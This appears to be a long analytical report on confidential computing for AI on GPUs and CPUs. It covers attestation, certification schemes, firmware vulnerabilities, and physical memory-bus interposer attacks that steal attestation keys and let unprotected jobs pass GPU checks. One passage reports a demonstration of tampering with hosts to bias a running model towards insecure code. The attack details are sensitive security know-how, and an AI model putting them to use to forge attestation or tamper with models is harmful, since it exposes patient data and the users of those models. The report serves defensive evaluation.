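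The team reported its findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed headers and signals. It did not recover any user's data or model weights, and it described the tampering as possible but did not demonstrate an attack. The hospital therefore has little reason to raise the administrator's success rate in its calculation.

An attack on the CPU side has shown that small leaks can still matter. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, TDXRay reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a CVM on Intel TDX. It did this without breaking any encryption, by observing how the software that splits text into tokens used the processor's cache. The hospital's records pass through the same kind of software before they reach the GPU.

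CUDA is the larger gap in what outsiders know, and it matters most to the hospital because patient records and model weights travel by that route. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch suitable keys and call encryption functions, but the programs that decide what to encrypt are closed-source. The team calls its account of this route "reasoned speculation".

### Verifying both chips on Google Cloud

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes a more practical test, which examined whether a customer could check a rented CPU and GPU together. The team used Google's early-access machines, which combined Intel TDX processors with H100s.

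On the CPU side, the researchers prepared their own operating-system image, calculated some of the fingerprints it should produce, and compared them with the CPU's report. One of the registers that record the start-up process matched exactly. They did not try to predict another, which varies more from one start to the next. They could also reproduce the fingerprint of Google's start-up firmware, but Google did not publish the source code. A customer could therefore confirm that the machine had started Google's approved firmware, but could not find out what that firmware does.

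Some of Intel's own software allowed the same kind of check. CENSUS used the source code to rebuild the program that signs TDX reports, and the result matched the fingerprint Intel had published. Intel offered no comparable method for the TDX module, which isolates CVMs from the host, so customers had to accept the module's fingerprint on trust.

The GPU produced a valid report too, but the two checks did not join. Intel's attestation service offered a combined CPU and GPU check that did not work on Google Cloud because of compatibility problems. CENSUS linked the checks by hand:

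1. The client sends a nonce to the CVM, which creates a new key pair and certificate.
2. The CPU's report includes the nonce and the certificate's fingerprint, and the client checks both.
3. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the CVM presents the same certificate.
4. Software in the CVM generates a second nonce, has the GPU checked by NVIDIA's service, and returns the result over that connection.
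5. The client checks NVIDIA's result and uploads its work.

This is a sensible chain, but the client doesn't choose the GPU's nonce. It has to trust the software in the CVM to request a fresh report from the GPU that will do the work. Like Cocos AI's design, the chain also depends on the CVM keeping its private key secret.

CENSUS also found that the GPU signs fingerprints of its own firmware, including firmware that the driver loads, but not of the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere when the CVM and GPU agree on their encryption keys, and the GPU's report would still be valid. Only the CPU-side check can catch this, and only if its list of expected values covers the driver. In Red Hat's set-up, that list starts empty, so a hospital that didn't fill it in would leave the driver unchecked.

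CENSUS concluded that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's reports. This also affects the independence test, because Intel could re-sign an altered report without breaking the certificate chain. CENSUS considers such misuse unlikely. It also found and reported an ordinary bug in Intel's attestation service. It advises customers to compare the service's result with the original report, because otherwise they are trusting an online service instead of the hardware.

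### Has the gap closed?

Later software has closed much of this gap. Intel now documents a combined check for its processors and NVIDIA's GPUs, and Red Hat demonstrated one in 2026, so customers no longer have to build every link themselves. A combined result still doesn't prove that both chips are in the same machine, and the composite draft makes that proof optional.

TDISP, which eliminates the bounce buffer, would connect the two chips more tightly, but products were slow to adopt it. NVIDIA (2025) still listed the bounce buffer for single Hopper and Blackwell B200 GPUs in its August 2025 release notes. Gu and colleagues found the same limitation in the notes for the later driver version 590. Linux added initial support for encrypting the PCIe link and authenticating devices in February 2026, with more planned for later versions.

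CENSUS also could not divide the H100 into isolated slices for several customers, and did not establish whether Google, the driver or the hardware was the cause. The CVM crashed with a newer driver than the deployment guide specified. The team recommended keeping to the specified version, which is reasonable for stability but makes it harder to install security fixes quickly.

### What certifiers see and what they publish

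Gu and colleagues worked without NVIDIA's internal documents. A formal evaluator sees more of this material, but the manufacturer normally pays for the evaluation and chooses which product to submit.

The H100 has passed one formal evaluation. *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by the consultancy Corsec, reports that the GPU reached Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, with certificate number 5446. Corsec helped NVIDIA obtain the certificate. The standard has four levels, and Level 2 mainly adds requirements for visible signs of physical tampering and control over who may operate the module. A FIPS laboratory examines how a product encrypts data and handles keys, but does not test whether the host can reach another customer's GPU memory, so the certificate does not resolve the questions raised by the IBM and Ohio State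 study.

FIPS certificates apply to exact versions. NIST (2025) allows a manufacturer to label a product compliant only while the product uses the validated version, and offers no warranty. This can put compliance and security in conflict. If the hospital's contract requires a validated module and an urgent NVIDIA firmware fix changes that module, the hospital may have to choose between the certified version and the safer one until the new version is validated.

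The wait for a certificate can be long. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, from a project that tracks security certificates, shows that the H100 entered testing in February 2024 and was still there in July 2025. Testing is only the first stage. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for a security component in Amazon's Nitro cards shows a 301-day wait before the next step began. Certificates therefore tend to arrive when customers are already buying the next generation of chips.

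NVIDIA has submitted a newer component, the security controller for its Vera server CPU. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026) shows it in review from 16 September 2026. NIST's *IUT List* (2026) for late November includes AMD's Versal, a programmable chip that can accelerate AI work. Being on that list is little evidence of security, because NIST does not have detailed information about a module until the laboratory sends its report.

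A Common Criteria evaluation tests the security functions that a manufacturer or a shared profile defines, so it could cover isolation as well as encryption. At higher levels, the laboratory also examines detailed designs and source code. But none of the main CPU platforms had such an evaluation when ANSSI looked in October 2025. Without a certificate for the CVM that controls the GPU, one for the H100 would have been of limited use.

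Before the Open Compute Project began its S.A.F.E. programme in 2023, cloud companies commissioned their own firmware audits and kept the results to themselves. Microsoft acknowledges that this created an exclusive group of informed buyers. S.A.F.E. gives reviewers a common method and a way to publish a short report. In January 2026, the project added a separate set of requirements for what manufacturers build, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

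Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, explain the process from a reviewer's side. The manufacturer provides internal design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers, and the reviewers can read the firmware's source code. There are three scopes, each building on the one before:

- Scope 1 looks for flaws that would compromise a single component.
- Scope 2 examines how components interact. In one device, the reviewers found unclear boundaries between the main system and a new TEE, which could have let an attacker in one exploit the other.
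- Scope 3 adds resistance to physical attack. In one project, the reviewers injected faults into a chip to bypass its start-up checks and concluded that such attacks were plausible.

The hospital would need to know which scope a review covered, because even an excellent Scope 1 report could contain nothing about the link between the CVM and the GPU. Even Scope 3 reviews can vary in depth. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) recommends that physical testing "ideally" include the chip's hardware design code, so a review could omit it.

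S.A.F.E. reviews do not produce a pass or fail result. The full report is confidential, and Kondziela and colleagues write that nothing becomes public unless the manufacturer asks. Reviewers can withhold the short report if they did not get enough information. A manufacturer that wants to claim S.A.F.E. endorsement must publish the short report for that exact product and firmware, including any unresolved flaws. A missing report could therefore mean a bad review, an unpublished good one or no review.

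| Scheme | What the evaluator sees | What buyers can read | Accelerators and related chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | The encryption module, its documents and source code | Certificate and security policy | H100 validated at Level 2; Vera's controller in review; AMD Versal in testing |
| Common Criteria | Design documents, and source code at higher levels | Certificate, security target and summary report | None of the main CPU platforms by October 2025 |
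| S.A.F.E. | Internal documents, source code and engineers | A short report, if the manufacturer agrees | No pass or fail; endorsement applies to one product and firmware version |
| Caliptra | The published design | The same design | No certificate; a finished chip may differ from the design |

Caliptra, the open root of trust, lets anyone do the design review that IOActive recommends without asking the manufacturer. That review would help answer questions about start-up and signing keys, but it would not open CUDA or the GPU's other firmware, where Gu and colleagues had to stop their analysis. A GPU with a fully published root of trust could still sign an accurate report about closed firmware that has a serious flaw.

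### After someone finds a flaw

Much of the software that could undermine a GPU server runs outside the GPU. Servers have a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets staff control the machine remotely even when it is off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own security team found 18 vulnerabilities in the firmware of such controllers and built nine working exploits.

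These flaws strengthen the case for confidential computing. The threat model assumes that the attacker controls this computer, so data on the GPU should stay protected even after a successful exploit. Without confidential mode, an outsider who took over the controller could gain much the same power as a malicious administrator. The hospital's calculation used a 2% chance of an attack by an administrator, and counting outsiders who can gain an administrator's powers would raise that figure.

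Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, worked with NVIDIA on a demonstration of what an attacker might do with such access. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) confirms NVIDIA's role. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports Eclypsium's finding that a small change while a model is running could bias it, for example towards writing insecure code. The easiest target was the machine hosting the model, including its operating system and graphics drivers. In confidential mode, the host's administrator would have to get past the CVM's encryption to change those parts, but an intruder already inside the CVM would not. Eclypsium sells monitoring for this kind of equipment. The demonstration supports the claim that such tampering is possible but contains no evidence of how often it happens.

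Once someone finds a flaw in attested firmware, four things normally have to happen before the hospital is safe again:

1. The manufacturer signs repaired firmware and publishes its reference values.
2. The cloud company installs the firmware and resets the machines.
3. The manufacturer marks the old version as outdated or revokes its reference values.
4. The hospital's broker refuses keys to machines that still run the old version.

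The hospital controls only the last step. Until the third or fourth step, a machine with a publicly known flaw can pass attestation because its old firmware has a valid signature and matches the reference values.

Two flaws in eight-GPU Hopper machines show how awkward the second step can be. In a March 2025 alert, the UAE Cyber Security Council rated one of them 8.1 out of 10 for severity. That flaw let someone with administrative access to the server's management controller take over a second controller for the GPUs. The other let a customer write to a forbidden setting and cause a denial of service. Firmware 1.6.0 fixed both. However, NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that this version could make a GPU disappear from the system during start-up in Protected PCIe mode, which NVIDIA uses for confidential jobs across eight Hopper GPUs. NVIDIA recommends version 1.7.0 for that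 mode, so an operator that had installed the security fix promptly might have needed another update to keep its machines working.

Attackers may also try to reinstall old firmware, which still has a genuine NVIDIA signature. From version 1.8.0, NVIDIA does not support returning to version 1.7.1 or earlier. "Not supported" could mean that the hardware blocks the downgrade or only that NVIDIA won't help with it, so a broker should set its own minimum version. The broker also needs a rule for reference values marked "CERTHOLD" in the same matrix. A certificate hold is ordinarily a suspension that the issuer can reverse, and a cautious hospital would withhold keys until NVIDIA lifted it.

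Some failed checks are false alarms. Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by burning a fuse, which changes the measurements in their reports. According to NVIDIA, drivers before version 550.127.05 don't recognise the change and report a mismatch. A newer driver fixes this. But if most failures turn out to be harmless, staff may start approving exceptions without investigating, and the hospital would then fail the enforcement test.

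There is little public evidence on how long vulnerable machines keep passing verification. According to Unmitigated Risk, the 2022 study SGX.Fail found that machines using SGX, Intel's older TEE technology, kept their "trusted" status for months after researchers disclosed flaws in them. Manufacturers have a reason to delay revocation, because revoking immediately would block every customer whose cloud company had not yet updated its servers. The sample result in the composite draft includes an outdated processor but still has an "affirming" status, which suggests that verifiers may continue to allow such delays.

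This delay reduces the benefit of withholding keys from failed machines, which was worth €140,000 a year in the hospital's invented figures. If a known flaw let administrators defeat the TEE for 90 days, and attacks were spread evenly over the year, the hospital would lose about €35,000 of that benefit. The loss could be higher, since a sensible attacker would strike soon after learning of the flaw. Every attestation report from those 90 days would still look satisfactory to an auditor who checked only the signature and overall status.

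### Keys that outlast their algorithms

Firmware updates can't replace a secret in a chip's fuses. Intel protects the secrets in its processors with a wrapping key that, as CENSUS explains, all chips of the same microarchitecture share. In March 2026, according to Unmitigated Risk, the researcher Mark Ermolov extracted this key from Gemini Lake, a family of low-cost Intel processors. Intel can't change the key in chips it has already sold. Server processors have a different microarchitecture and so should have a different key, and an attacker would still need the encrypted secrets from each chip. The extraction therefore doesn't break TDX, but it shows that a key meant to last for a chip's whole life may not stay secret that long.

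In the TEE.fail attack on Intel and AMD processors, researchers showed that an attacker can steal an individual chip's signing key. The manufacturer can revoke that chip's certificate once it learns of the theft. Revocation is much less effective if the signature algorithm itself is broken, because an attacker can then forge a signature for any chip.

CENSUS found that Intel TDX signs its reports with an elliptic-curve key. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private half of such a key from the public half, which appears in the certificate, without opening a server or extracting anything from it. Post-quantum signatures, such as the ML-DSA scheme that NIST standardised in 2024, are designed to resist this, but they are much larger. With a common version of ML-DSA, the keys and signatures in a chain of five certificates would take about 26 kilobytes, compared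 with about 1 kilobyte for a typical elliptic-curve scheme. A server can handle that easily, but a small start-up controller may not have been built for it.

The chips already in use are a bigger problem than size. A firmware update could probably enable a GPU to create a post-quantum attestation key, but on the H100 the device identity key has to sign the certificate for that new key. If the device identity key uses an algorithm that attackers can break, they can certify a post-quantum key of their own, which defeats the upgrade. The boot code that checks the first piece of firmware is another obstacle, because nobody can change it after manufacture.

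The manufacturer would need another way to recognise its old chips. Intel may have one, because it keeps a copy of a secret from each processor. That copy also lets Intel re-sign reports, a power CENSUS criticised, so limiting Intel's power over attestation might also remove a way to repair it. Customers of a manufacturer that keeps no such copy might have to replace their hardware.

Quantum-resistant signatures are less urgent than quantum-resistant encryption in one respect, because a forged report helps an attacker only while somebody still accepts its signature algorithm, whereas an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later. The host can copy everything that passes through the bounce buffer, so if the CVM and GPU agreed on their keys with a method that quantum computers can break, patient records from 2026 could become readable decades later, within the patients'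 lifetimes. Old compliance records are also vulnerable, because someone who could forge signatures in the future could backdate attestation reports. A public register that fixed the date of each genuine report would make that much harder.

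## What laboratory attacks with physical access have shown

An attacker can forge attestation reports without a quantum computer if the signing key passes through ordinary memory that the attacker can observe. In autumn 2025, academic researchers disclosed three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the wires between server processors and their memory. The processor encrypts the data it sends along these wires. The attacks exploited how Intel and AMD use the cipher, without breaking the cipher itself.

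### Three attacks on memory traffic

In each attack, the researchers fitted an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. KU Leuven says its interposer costs less than €50 and that an attacker needs only limited physical access to the server's motherboard.

The Battering RAM device behaves normally until someone flips a switch. It then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, so the attacker can corrupt encrypted memory or restore an old copy of it (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack affected AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's older SGX, which protects individual programs. It let the researchers read and change SGX-protected memory at will, according to Intel (2025). The fixes Intel and AMD had made after the Leuven team's earlier BadRAM attack did not stop Battering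 RAM.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses an interposer on the DDR4 memory bus to read traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the interposer uses second-hand electronics and costs less than $1,000. The researchers extracted the SGX report-signing key from a machine they described as "in fully trusted status", as quoted in Briefly's *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX ECDSA Key via DDR4 Memory-Bus Interposer*. They told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with this key can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running the code where anyone can read it.

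Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. Battering RAM had already defeated SEV-SNP, which protects CVMs on AMD processors, but neither attack reached Intel's TDX, which runs on newer processors with DDR5. About a month later, in *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended WireTap to DDR5 on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors, showing that CVMs on Intel processors were not safe either. They built their equipment for under $1,000 with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated logic analyser. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

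| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |
| Equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Method | Redirects memory traffic | Observes memory traffic | Observes memory traffic |
| State of the machine | Earlier fixes did not help | Fully trusted | Intel machine rated "UpToDate"; newest version of SEV-SNP |
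| Obtained | Access to SGX-protected memory | Key that signs SGX reports | Key that certifies SGX and TDX reports; signing keys from inside an AMD CVM |

TDX depends on SGX because a single small Intel program, running under SGX, holds the key that certifies both kinds of report. Chuang and colleagues extracted that key and could then sign any SGX or TDX report without running a TEE.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says the attack takes about 15 minutes, compared with under 45 minutes for WireTap. It also says a forged TDX report full of nonsensical fingerprints still received Intel's highest trust rating. The post's writer works at Ritual, a blockchain company that relies on TEEs and so has reason to want the problem solved.

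The AMD result was narrower. AMD's processors sign their attestation reports in a separate security processor, and TEE.fail didn't extract the key used there. It did extract signing keys that OpenSSL was using inside a CVM. An attacker who had tampered with a machine could therefore steal secrets from a CVM running on it, but could not forge AMD's attestation with TEE.fail alone.

The attacker needs control of the host's operating system as well as the hardware, which is not very hard for someone who owns the server. It doesn't have to be the server the hospital rents, because an ordinary verifier accepts any genuine, up-to-date chip. An attacker could take the key from a server at home and use it to impersonate a machine in a guarded data centre.

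### Why the encryption allowed it

Server processors encrypt memory deterministically. In simplified form:

$$C=E_K(a,m)$$

Here *m* is the data, *a* is its address in memory, *K* is a secret key, and *C* is the encrypted result that travels along the wires. If the program writes the same data to the same address twice, *C* is the same both times. Suppose the hospital's software writes each patient's test result, positive or negative, to the same address, one after another. An observer can't decrypt the results but can see which patients share one, and an observer who learns one patient's result can then work out all the others.

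Signing a report leaks information in much the same way. The signing program reads table entries that depend on a secret number. An observer who can recognise repeated ciphertexts can work out that number and, from it, the key. OpenSSL's signing code is designed to take the same time whatever the secret number is, which is a good defence against timing attacks but does not hide repeated ciphertexts.

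AMD had already tried to deal with this problem on Zen 5 processors with ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory. This blocks attacks through software, but it doesn't stop an interposer, which reads the wires directly.

NVIDIA avoided the weakness on the connection between CPU and GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that if identical messages always produced identical ciphertexts, an observer could learn about the system, which they call "unacceptable". The GPU link therefore uses a fresh starting value for every message. It also attaches a tag that reveals tampering. As a result, patient records have stronger encryption on their way to the GPU than in the CVM's own memory.

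### How an unprotected job passed the GPU check

TEE.fail steals keys from the CPU on which trust in the GPU depends. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker can use those keys to compromise NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing. That is true of the system as a whole, but the researchers didn't break the GPU's encryption or extract its signing key.

Suppose an attacker with a stolen Intel key runs the hospital's software on an unprotected machine and signs a false report that it is running in a CVM. The hospital's broker also requires a GPU report. Chuang and colleagues found that they could present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. That report was genuine and correctly described an NVIDIA chip with approved firmware. But nothing tied it to the machine running the job, so a broker that checked both signatures would release the key to the patient records.

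They demonstrated this on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running packaged applications under TDX. They chose two applications, one that hosts Jupyter notebooks (interactive documents containing code) and one that serves as a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its contracts confidential with a master key shared among its servers. They extracted a server's private key from its protected program and used it to obtain the master key, without forging any attestation. Better attestation would not have prevented this, because the server was a real TEE and its private key still leaked from memory.

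### Would a shared nonce have stopped it?

The shared nonce in MITRE's framework prevents an attacker from reusing a GPU report from another session, provided the CPU is honest.

Linking the CPU and GPU reports through their nonces wouldn't stop someone who holds the CPU's signing key. The nonces are not secret, so the forger can calculate both and put the right one in the forged CPU report. A genuine GPU in another machine can then sign a fresh report containing the other nonce. The verifier recomputes the nonces and finds that they match, but the match shows only that someone sent the right values to both signers.

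A tighter design could put a fingerprint of the encrypted session between the CVM and the GPU into both reports, which would make it harder to borrow a GPU from an unwitting owner. But a forger who owned a GPU could open a session with it from ordinary software, because the GPU doesn't check that it is connected to a real CVM. The forger would then write the matching fingerprint into the CPU report. Any link that relies on the CPU's signature fails if the attacker can forge that signature.

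If an attacker runs a fake CVM, even a perfect link between the CVM and the GPU would protect little, because the records reach the CVM first and the attacker can copy them there.

### The chip makers' replies

Intel replied to Battering RAM and WireTap that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy against physical attackers and no protection against tampering or replay. It pointed to a 2021 paper in which it had already excluded such attacks, and did not plan to issue a CVE. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept that position and listed fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

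NVIDIA's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper of August 2025 puts "basic physical attacks" in scope and excludes only sophisticated ones. One of its stated goals is to ensure that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code. TEE.fail used a DDR memory interposer that a hobbyist could build, so NVIDIA would have difficulty calling the attack sophisticated. But the white paper leaves encryption of the CVM's memory to the CPU makers, so NVIDIA's products could not meet the goal without protection that its partners did not offer. Intel had excluded this kind of attack four years earlier.

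NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a newer reference design, excludes physical attack. It also says data-centre and support staff should be unable to see model weights or decrypted memory "through normal platform control". That qualification means the statement doesn't cover a technician with an interposer, but a customer could easily overlook it.

NVIDIA's promotional material has fewer qualifications. *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* treats the cloud provider as untrusted, and its list of remaining risks omits physical attacks. On its product page, NVIDIA offers protection "regardless of where the platform or workload is running". A hospital that read only this material would probably conclude that it didn't need to trust the cloud provider.

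That conclusion is wrong, because the cloud company always has physical access to its own servers. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) argues that physical access is exactly the threat that secure enclaves (another name for TEEs) are supposed to handle. Intel and AMD had published their exclusions in advance, so the attacks didn't contradict their technical documents. But the promise to customers must be conditional. The hospital can keep out the operator's software and remote staff if it trusts the operator to keep everyone else away from the hardware. MITRE's framework makes the same assumption, relying on the data centre's locks and guards to stop physical attacks.

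The replies also affect compliance records. There is no patch to install, so a vulnerable machine keeps its "UpToDate" rating. An auditor who looks for missing patches or open CVEs will find nothing wrong, although the weakness is public and will remain for the life of the processor.

### Which attackers remain

The interposer attacks are most relevant to attackers who can touch a server, but they also affect what other attackers can do. In 2026, researchers found further flaws that can be exploited without physical access.

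| Attacker | Position after the attacks of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Remote intruder on the host | Can't install an interposer, but could use a key that someone else stole |
| Another tenant | In scope for the chip makers, who can usually repair the flaws |
| Rogue administrator | In scope, but some machines have flaws that software alone can exploit |
| Data-centre technician | Excluded; the operator's physical security is the defence |
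| State | Largely excluded, especially if it can compel the operator or the chip maker |

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes how another tenant's malicious CVM could exploit speculative execution to leak memory from Intel's TDX module one bit at a time. Intel published advisories for this flaw and a related one. Unlike the memory encryption, the module is software that Intel can update.

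*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes a more serious attack available to a rogue administrator. The attack uses only software and targets AMD's Milan server processors, which date from 2021. The researchers exploited a flaw in firmware decryption to run their own code on AMD's security processor. Weak access controls then let them read a secret from the chip's fuses.

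AMD's chips combine that secret with the firmware version to produce the key that signs attestation reports. Someone who has the secret can calculate the key for any version, including the latest, so a compromised machine can pass as fully updated. The demonstration shows that an attacker does not need to open the server on Milan, but it does not cover AMD's newer processors.

A second route uses the tables in which a host describes its hardware to a CVM. These tables can contain small programs, which the CVM's operating system runs with access to the CVM's private memory. The Ethereum forum post reports that Edgeless Systems reproduced this attack, called BadAML, on an AMD machine. It adds that Google Cloud published no signed reference values for the tables, so customers there had no good way to detect a malicious table.

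Anyone who wants to attack a server inside a large data centre, including a technician, has to get equipment past guards and biometric locks, fit it to a live system and leave with the data. The forum post calls this "loud" because several people are likely to notice. That is a reasonable argument about the hospital's own server, but the data centre's security doesn't protect against a key stolen elsewhere.

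A government can act more quietly by ordering the cloud company to help. The forum post gives the example of national security letters, which can forbid the company to tell its customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. They are a weak example because they cover subscriber and billing records, not the contents of memory. The surveillance laws that worry European customers reach further. The post also suggests, as speculation, that chip makers keep root keys that a court could demand.

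In a remark quoted in the post, Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before she left for Apple, says she thinks it is a bad idea to remove the host from the trust boundary, because no security layer is perfect. She sees a more modest purpose for the technology: "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". If she is right, even an imperfect barrier is useful, because a company can more credibly object to an order that would require it to attack its own servers.

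The hospital's invented figures show which of these changes matters most. Confidential computing was worth only €3,000 a year against physical attackers, so losing that protection entirely would cost little. It was worth €140,000 against malicious administrators, whose success rate fell from 90% to 20%. Suppose one such administrator in ten can obtain a stolen key, and that those who do succeed 90% of the time. The average success rate rises to 27%:

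$$2\%\times(90\%-27\%)\times €10\text{ million}=€126{,}000$$

The hospital loses €14,000, nearly five times the value of the whole physical-attacker row. It would lose the full €140,000 if every malicious administrator had such a key. A cheap physical attack is dangerous mainly because its results can be copied and passed to people who have no physical access to a server.

### Stronger memory encryption

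One fix is to detect tampering. On fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 models with performance cores, Intel offers a mode that stores a check value with each block of memory. Intel says this mode gives additional protection against address redirection of the kind used in Battering RAM. The check value is 28 bits long, so a random change would pass about once in 268 million attempts. A more capable interposer might replay the data and its check value together, and the security company Fortanix has reported to Intel a potential attack that needs a device capable of replay.

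This mode doesn't solve the problem that WireTap and TEE.fail exploited. Those attacks only observe traffic, and a check for tampering has nothing to detect. To hide repeated data, the processor would need to include a value *n* that changes on every write:

$$C=E_K(a,n,m)$$

Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers worked this way and resisted this class of attack, but it protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. Intel dropped the changing value in the server version, which supports up to a terabyte.

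There are too many values of *n* to store inside the processor, and an attacker could replay old ones if they were kept unprotected in ordinary memory. A common solution is a tree of check values with only the top stored in the processor. With 64-byte memory blocks and eight entries per branch, the tree needs about 8 levels for 512 megabytes and about 12 for a terabyte. In the worst case, the processor has to check every level before it can trust one block. Caches would avoid much of that work, but AI jobs that move large amounts of data could still slow down noticeably.

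Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption engine through a microcode update. The hospital would therefore have to wait for new processors, and the cloud company would have to buy them. In their replies, neither Intel nor AMD committed to building them.

### Proof of who holds the machine

Stronger encryption is years away, so several groups want attestation reports to show who controls the machine. Intel already advises relying parties to understand how well a platform is physically protected, but an ordinary attestation report does not include that information.

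Every server processor with a TEE has a unique identifier. *TEE Anchor*, published by a researcher at the Japanese company Acompany in September 2026, proposes that an organisation read this identifier from each of its machines and sign a certificate for it. The hospital's verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then confirms that the identifier in the report matches one of those certificates.

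This method stops an attacker who steals a key from a server they keep at home. Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to the chip it came from, so a forged report carries that chip's identifier, and the organisation has never signed a certificate for that chip. The organisation can also withdraw a machine without waiting for the manufacturer to revoke anything.

The extra check takes little computing time. In tests, it took 5.2 milliseconds on Intel TDX, adding 36% to the time for a local verification. On SGX it took 5.5 milliseconds but added only 4.5%, because verification there already involved a call to Microsoft's online service. Keeping an accurate list of machines as the organisation buys, moves and sells them is a larger burden.

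| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation the verifier trusts | Covers CPUs, not GPUs |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel only |
| AMD's VLEK, a signing key issued to cloud companies | The cloud company, through AMD | AMD only, and intended for cloud companies |
| Proof of Cloud | Independent witnesses who inspect machines | Someone has to check every CPU |

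The Ethereum forum post described the software for Intel's scheme as unfinished, but by September Intel was shipping it as part of its attestation tools. According to the post's survey of cloud companies, Microsoft Azure already signed a statement that a CVM was running in Azure. Google Cloud didn't offer an equivalent for its ordinary CVMs, although work on one was reportedly under way. Without it, someone could run Google's published firmware outside Google's data centers and produce a report that looked as if it came from Google.

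Blockchain networks quickly added such controls because many had allowed anyone with a valid report to join. According to the post, every network that responded publicly to the attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

All these schemes again require some trust in the operator. TEE Anchor assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines, and its authenticity depends on that organisation's security. If the cloud company signs certificates for its own servers, the hospital is relying on the company it wanted to exclude, so the arrangement fails the independence test for physical attacks. A technician who steals a key from one of those servers will also pass the new check until somebody notices the theft and withdraws the certificate.

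The hospital trusts the company with less than it would on an ordinary server. It relies on the company to guard the building and keep an honest list, but an administrator working remotely still has to defeat the TEE. Independent witnesses could reduce that trust further, but Proof of Cloud's working version depends on people visiting machines, and a visit doesn't show who opens the server afterward.

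The hospital could also buy its own server, record the processor's identifier and place the machine in a locked cage at someone else's data centre. It would then sign the certificate itself and need the operator only for power, cooling and physical security. It would have to make sure nobody had extracted the key before delivery, which is a real concern with second-hand equipment. Intel's factory reset helps because it gives the processor a new identity, so reports forged under the old one won't match the owner's certificate.

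## What surveys and deployed systems show

Most organisations rent servers from a cloud company rather than buy and physically secure their own, so their protection depends on what that company lets them check and whether they check it. Surveys give some idea of why organisations adopt confidential computing and what they find difficult. Studies of working systems show where customers still have to trust the provider.

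### Why organisations adopt it

In July 2025, the market-research firm IDC surveyed 600 people about confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members sell or support the technology, sponsored the survey. *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025) reports the results. The respondents were managers or above in seven countries, at organisations with 500 to 10,000 employees, and all worked weekly on systems for confidential or regulated data.

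Of the 600, 18% said their organisation used confidential computing in production, and 57% said it was piloting or testing it. Production use was 37% in financial services but only 8% outside finance, healthcare and government. Some respondents may have overstated their use, since 89% in France reported production use or a pilot but only 73% called themselves familiar or very familiar with the concept. The question covered every kind of confidential computing, so the results don't show how many organisations used a GPU in confidential mode.

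Bues' best-known figure on regulation is that 77% of organisations are more likely to consider confidential computing because of DORA. IDC asked how DORA's requirements had "impacted your consideration of confidential computing", and the 77% combines the 25% who answered "much more likely" with the 52% who answered "a little more likely". DORA applies to financial firms in the EU, but IDC put the question to all 600 respondents, of whom 165 were in France or Germany and 100 worked in finance across all countries surveyed. The 77% therefore includes many people whose employers DORA doesn't cover.

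IDC also asked respondents to rate a list of security and privacy issues. Protection from outside attackers was a top priority for 68%, compliance with privacy rules for 60%, keeping workloads private from cloud providers for 55%, and DORA compliance for 22% (44% in finance). In the main text, Bues gives lower figures for the first three (56%, 50% and 45%) and doesn't explain the difference, though the order is the same. In both sets of figures, buyers care about both security and compliance, with security slightly ahead.

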